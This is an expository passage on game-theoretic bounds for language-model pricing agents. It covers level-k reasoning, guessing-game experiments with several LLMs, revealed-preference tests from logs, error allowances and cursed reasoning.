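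Suppose the second player chooses high in the first stage. If the first player chooses low, planning a higher action for the game that follows raises its payoff from 5 to 13. If it chooses high, the players never reach that game, so the same change of plan leaves its payoff at 8. The definition doesn't allow a change to raise the payoff in the first case and make no difference in the second. Almost any plan for a sequential game includes instructions for situations that never arise, so this problem is hard to avoid. Feng and Sabarwal prove that the games satisfying the definition have measure zero among all two-stage games with two actions per player, so a game that satisfies it would almost certainly stop doing so after small random changes to its payoffs.

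Requiring only that best responses rise with the other player's plan is much less restrictive. The example meets this condition, as do many other two-stage games. These games still have a highest and a lowest subgame-perfect equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player's plan is a best response from every point in the game onwards.

But even this weaker condition leaves little room for threats. Feng and Sabarwal show that if a player's best responses rise in this way, and no two outcomes give equal payoffs, its best first action depends only on the other player's first action, not on the other player's plans for the second stage. A threat works only if those plans affect the first action, as when an agent charges 30 today because its rival would charge 12 tomorrow if it didn't.

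## Testing whether language-model agents respond as the theory assumes

A pricing agent that meets its rival only once has nothing to gain from threats, but it can still charge a price outside the one-round bound if it doesn't respond to its beliefs as the theory assumes. An analyst should therefore test three assumptions before relying on the bound. First, the agent must act as if it has a stable objective, so rewording its instructions without changing its profits shouldn't change its price. Second, its price must not fall when it expects its rival to charge more. Third, it must reason through enough rounds of elimination for the interval to be narrow.

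### What models do in guessing games

Most of the evidence comes from a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects higher guesses should guess higher. If payoffs fall with the distance between a guess and the target, the guesses are complements, and in a large group each round of eliminating dominated guesses lowers the highest remaining guess by about a third, from 100 to 66.7, then 44.4, and so on toward 0.

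Researchers use levels to describe how far a player reasons. A level-0 player guesses 50, and a player at any higher level best responds to players one level below. In a large group, level 1 guesses 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8. People averaged about 37 in Rosemarie Nagel's original 1995 experiment.

In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) ran a two-player version 25 times with each of four models. They reworded the rules to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

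| Player | Mean guess | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Human students | 35.6 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 1.28 |
| Human professionals | 27.7 | 1.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9 | 1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.3 | 2.92 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 3.69 |

With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a guess of 0 can't lose. About 10% of the students and 36% of the professionals chose 0, but none of the models did. GPT-4o had the highest estimated level but still missed this answer, which doesn't require predicting the other player's guess.

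The estimates also depend on the assumed payoffs. In the paper's formal model, players' payoffs depend on their distance from the target, so the best response to a rival's guess is half of it rather than two-thirds. If each level halves the guess, GPT-4o's mean guess of 11.2 is about level 2, close to the average of 2.3 reasoning steps that the researchers measured in its explanations.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on an 18-player version of the game. The prompt explained the rules without naming the game. At most sampling temperatures, guesses fell as size increased among the models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, which suggests that larger models reason through more steps. But this trend leaves out the other two models, and four guesses would fall in this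 order by chance one time in 24.

Of the two exceptions, the 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.4 at every setting, which is what two steps of reasoning would give from a starting guess of 100. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 when compressed to four bits per parameter, 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. An analyst should therefore test the exact version of a model that its owner will use, because a more compressed copy may behave very differently.

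### Whether depth changes with the opponent

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the guessing game against opponents described as humans, as other AI models, or as AI models "like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times. The table shows median guesses for some of the models.

| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
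|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, and 12 of these had a median of 0 in both AI conditions. Kim interprets this as self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models expect AI opponents to guess lower and so guess lower themselves, which is the direction the theory requires. The experiment can't measure how strongly they respond, because the prompts never stated what the others would guess.

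These results also suggest that a model's depth of reasoning isn't fixed. GPT-5 looks like a level-2 player against humans but guesses 0 against other AI models. A model may guess high because it expects shallow reasoning from its opponents, so a high guess doesn't show that it is unable to reason further.

People make the same adjustment. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 72 students guessed 29 on average against two other people and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Both models guessed 50. A guess of 28.6 against them would have hit the target exactly, so the students' confidence in the models moved their average guess further from the target.

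Kim's prompts named the game, and its solution of 0 is in many textbooks. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models retrieve the known solutions of famous games rather than compute them from the payoffs. Teo proposes tests of this idea but doesn't run them. If Teo is right, a guess of 0 is weak evidence of how a model would set prices under an unfamiliar demand formula.

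Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, avoid some of this problem by building one new game and changing the payoffs of three known ones. In each game, every level they tested leads to a different action, so a single choice reveals the level. The models faced opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct replies were at levels 1 to 10.

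When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54% of trials, but it was within one level at least 91% of the time. Its individual best-response calculations were sound, but it usually stopped one step early.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the level from 30 of the opponent's past actions. Even when those actions were fairly consistent, accuracy was 81% to 91% in one game, 55% to 66% in another, 10% to 18% in the third and below 3% in the last. These aren't guessing games, and best responses in them don't always rise with the other players' actions. In the new game, the best reply rises from 11 to 20 when the neighbours' number falls from 14 to 13.

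An agent that misjudges its opponent's level makes a wrong forecast, but the interval already allows for wrong forecasts within the range that remains. An agent can fall outside the interval if it fails to best respond to its own forecast. Zhang and Sarkar also found this second kind of mistake. In one game, the models correctly expected the opponent to ask for 52, to which the best reply was 50, but they asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

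### Using the bound when reasoning is shallow

A bound can still hold for an agent that reasons for only a few rounds. *Cursed Rationalizability* proves that level-k choices always survive k rounds of elimination, whatever guess the reasoning starts from. A level-1 choice is a best response to a choice in the initial range, so it survives the first round. A level-2 choice is a best response to a level-1 choice, so it survives the second, and so on.

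In the main pricing example, the interval after two rounds for an agent with a cost of 2 is 8.75 to 16.75. A level-2 agent that starts from a rival price of 30 and holds the highest belief about costs charges 16.75, the top of the interval. If it starts from a random price between 0 and 30, which averages 15, it charges between 12.5 and 13.

The starting guess must lie in the initial range. If the agent wrongly thinks its rival might start from 40, when the cap is 30, it can charge as much as 19.25 after two rounds of otherwise correct reasoning.

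An analyst needs only a lower limit on an agent's depth of reasoning, since further reasoning can't move its price outside the round-2 interval. The interval covers the agent's price even if its rival doesn't reason at all, because that price depends on what the agent believes about the rival. In that case, though, the rival's price needs its own, wider interval.

Level-k reasoning is a special pattern, though. In cognitive-hierarchy models, a player believes its opponents are a mixture of lower levels. Suppose an agent with a cost of 2 believes there is an even chance that its rival will charge 30 without reasoning, and otherwise expects a price of 21.5, the highest average that survives one round. The agent charges about 18.9, which is above the round-2 interval even though it has considered a rival that reasons. Unless the analyst can rule out such mixtures, they can rely only on the round-1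 interval of 6 to 21.

### A test from logs

An analyst can use records of an agent's choices to test for rising best responses without knowing its payoffs. Quah and Shirai (2015), in *A revealed preference theory of monotone choice and strategic complementarity*, give an exact test for agents that choose one number from an interval. Each record must contain the agent's choice, the interval it could choose from, the other agents' choices, and anything else that affects its payoff.

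When an agent charges 13, it reveals that 13 is at least as good for it as any other price it could have charged in that situation. These comparisons are transitive, so if an agent reveals that 12 is at least as good as 5 and that 5 is at least as good as 13, then 12 must be at least as good as 13.

Suppose an agent chose a when the others' choices were low and a smaller number b when they were higher. The records fail the test if they show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, both that a was at least as good as b when the others' choices were low and that b was at least as good as a when they were higher. Quah and Shirai call the absence of such conflicts the axiom of revealed complementarity. They prove that records satisfy it exactly when some stable preference with rising best responses could have produced them.

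Here is an example for a pricing agent whose cost stays the same:

| Record | Rival's price | Permitted prices | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 to 30 | 13 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 to 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 to 30 | 5 |

Records 1 and 2 together pass the test. The agent charged less when its rival charged more, but only because it wasn't allowed to charge 13 again. Adding record 3 makes the data fail. Record 1 shows that 13 is at least as good as 12 against a rival price of 10, so if best responses rise with the rival's price, 13 must be strictly better than 12 against a rival price of 14. But records 2 and 3 show that, against 14, 12 is at least as good as 5 and 5 is at least as good as 13, so 12 is at least as good as 13.

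Comparing records 1 and 3 alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent couldn't charge 5 in record 1. This example has the same structure as one of Quah and Shirai's.

If the permitted range never changes, the test checks only that the agent's choice never falls when the others' choices rise. More records make this test much harder to pass by chance. An agent that picks prices at random passes half the time with two records at different rival prices, but only once in 120 times with five.

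The test makes no allowance for noise, so one typing error can make a set of a thousand otherwise good records fail. A practical version would report the smallest share of records that an analyst must delete for the rest to pass, and compare it with the share for random prices.

An agent can also pass the test without having the response slope of one half that the bounds for the pricing game require. An agent that always charges 12 has a slope of 0 and one that copies its rival's price has a slope of 1, yet both pass.

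Quah and Shirai assume that each player best responds to what the others actually did, but an agent responds to what it expected them to do. If the logs don't record the agent's forecasts, a failed test might mean only that the agent forecast badly.

The same records can be used to predict what an agent will do. If the agent always chooses from the same range of prices, and has charged 11 when a rival charged 10 and 14 when the rival charged 16, then it should charge between 11 and 14 when the rival charges 13. For agents that choose from finite lists, Quah and Shirai prove that the set of all equilibria consistent with the records has a highest and a lowest member. An analyst can therefore get bounds from observed behaviour alone, although the bounds will usually be wide when there are few records.

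### A direct test

An experiment can control the forecast that logs leave out. The analyst gives the agent its cost, the demand formula and the price limits, says that there is only one round, and then changes only the sentence about the rival. For an agent with a cost of 2, the correct answers are:

| Rival's stated price | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 6 | 8.5 | 11 | 13.5 | 16 | 18.5 | 21 |

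The analyst should send each prompt to about 20 fresh copies of the agent, with the tools and settings its owner will use. The analyst can then compare the slope of the answers with one half and record the largest deviation.

In the Qwen study, Teo used this design for a public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. The prompt stated what the other three would contribute, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, and Teo repeated each version 20 times. Depending on the randomness setting, the response slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.25 to 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

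A slope of 0.5 would be ideal in the pricing game, but the stated payoffs can't explain it here. A player gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so one maximizing its own tokens in that round should contribute nothing, whatever the others do. The models instead contribute more when the others do. They may be choosing based on fairness, or on reciprocity across the ten rounds mentioned in the prompt. In either case, bounds calculated from the stated payoffs would be wrong.

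The analyst can test whether the objective is stable by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the product's name or whether the rival is a human or an AI model. Kim found that the opponent's description changes the guess, but in that experiment the description was the only clue to what the opponent would do. If the prompt fixes the rival's price at 15 and the description still changes the agent's price, then either the agent doesn't expect the rival to charge 15 or its objective includes something other than profit. Also asking the agent to forecast the rival's price would help distinguish these two explanations.

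Changing the demand formula tests whether the agent calculates its best price or repeats a memorised answer. If sales are 14 − 2p + r, where p is the agent's price and r is its rival's, the profit-maximising price rises by a quarter of a unit for each unit increase in r. An agent that still raises its price by half a unit has probably learned a rule of thumb.

Testing how deeply an agent reasons requires prompts that describe the rival's reasoning but not its price. Suppose both sellers have a cost of 2 and the prompt says that the rival expects the agent to charge 30 and will set its own best price. The rival will charge 21, so the agent should charge 16.5. If the rival instead thinks the agent expects it to charge 30, the agent should charge 14.25, and with one more layer of reasoning it should charge 13.125. Each depth of reasoning has a different answer, as in Zhang and Sarkar's games.

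Barak and Costa-Gomes used similar checks on people. They tested whether each student could best respond to stated guesses, whether the student's own guess fitted their forecast of the others, and whether they ever chose 0 in a two-player game. Only one student in six passed all three. Separate checks like these show where an agent's reasoning fails, which the average guess alone doesn't show.

### How much error the bounds can absorb

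Real agents will miss their best responses by at least a little. Suppose each choice may miss by up to e, everyone knows this, and the response slope is b, which is below 1. An agent's own mistake can raise its highest choice by e. Its rival's highest choice also rises by e, which raises the agent's best response by be. The rival can make the same calculation, which adds b²e, and so on. The upper bound therefore rises by

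e + be + b²e + ... = e / (1 − b)

and the lower bound falls by the same amount.

A pricing agent that misses its best price by e loses e² in profit. If each agent could lose up to 1 this way, e is at most 1, and each bound moves outward by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The interval for an agent with a cost of 2 then widens from 11.5–12.5 to 9.5–14.5.

An agent with a cost of 2 that expects a rival price of 12 can earn 100, so a loss of 1 is only 1% of its profit, but it makes the interval five times as wide. Profit changes little near the best price, so an agent can earn close to the maximum even when its price is well off. In an extreme case, Zhang and Sarkar's models that asked for 70 missed the best reply by 20, but against an opponent asking for 52 they would have earned 70 points instead of 74. An analyst should therefore measure errors in the choice as well as in the payoff.

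Errors accumulate less when agents reason for fewer rounds. After two rounds, each bound moves outward by only e + be, so with e = 1 the interval from 8.75 to 16.75 widens to 7.25 to 18.25.

The formula is conservative because it allows for all errors being in the same direction. The pricing agents care only about each other's average price, so random errors that cancel out don't affect their forecasts. Suppose a single price can be off by up to 1, but the average error is at most 0.2 for every cost and forecast, and the agents know this. Each bound then moves by 1 for the agent's own error and by 0.2 for the effect of average errors on forecasts, which gives an interval of 10.3 to 13.7. The analyst can estimate both error limits by repeating each prompt in the direct test.

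Rare errors are harder to exclude. Testing each of the seven rival prices 20 times gives 140 answers. Even if no answer misses by more than 1, the true rate of larger misses on such prompts could still be about 2%.

### Agents that overlook what others know

Some mistakes are too systematic for an error allowance to cover. A cursed agent correctly predicts how often the others will take each action and how likely each state of the world is, but treats their actions as unrelated to the state. Bidders who make this mistake suffer the winner's curse, paying too much because they overlook that they are most likely to win when they have overestimated the prize. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* surveys experiments that include a study by Shah and colleagues in which GPT-4 made this mistake in auctions.

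*Cursed Rationalizability* gives an example in which the mistake reverses the prediction. Conditions are good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. Player 1 knows the conditions and takes part only if they are good. Player 2 decides whether to enter without knowing them. Staying out gives player 2 a payoff of 0. Entering gives 1 if player 1 takes part. If player 1 stays away, entering gives −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones.

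Player 1 stays out only when conditions are bad, so entering is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −0.5 to player 2, which should stay out. A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to stay out a quarter of the time, but thinks conditions would then still be good with probability 3/4. It values entering alone at −2 on average and entering overall at 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0.25, so it enters, and more rounds of reasoning don't correct the mistake.

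Bounds still exist for such agents if choices are complements in every state of the world. Each type of agent then has a highest and a lowest choice that survives elimination. The paper proves this for every degree of the mistake, from none to complete.

But the bounds for one degree of cursedness may not hold for another. In the example, the standard bounds allow only staying out, and the fully cursed bounds allow only entering. An agent that gives the cursed calculation a weight of χ and the correct one a weight of 1 − χ enters if χ is above 2/3. An analyst who doesn't know χ has to allow for both actions.

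As noted earlier, the mistake is harmless for the pricing agents with private costs. But it could matter if a rival seller knew how many buyers were coming, because the rival's price would then carry information about demand.

Two prompts can test for cursed reasoning. The first describes the game above. In the second, player 1 takes part at random with probability 3/4, whatever the conditions, so entering is worth 0.25 to any player 2. An agent that reasons correctly enters only in the random version, while a fully cursed agent enters in both.
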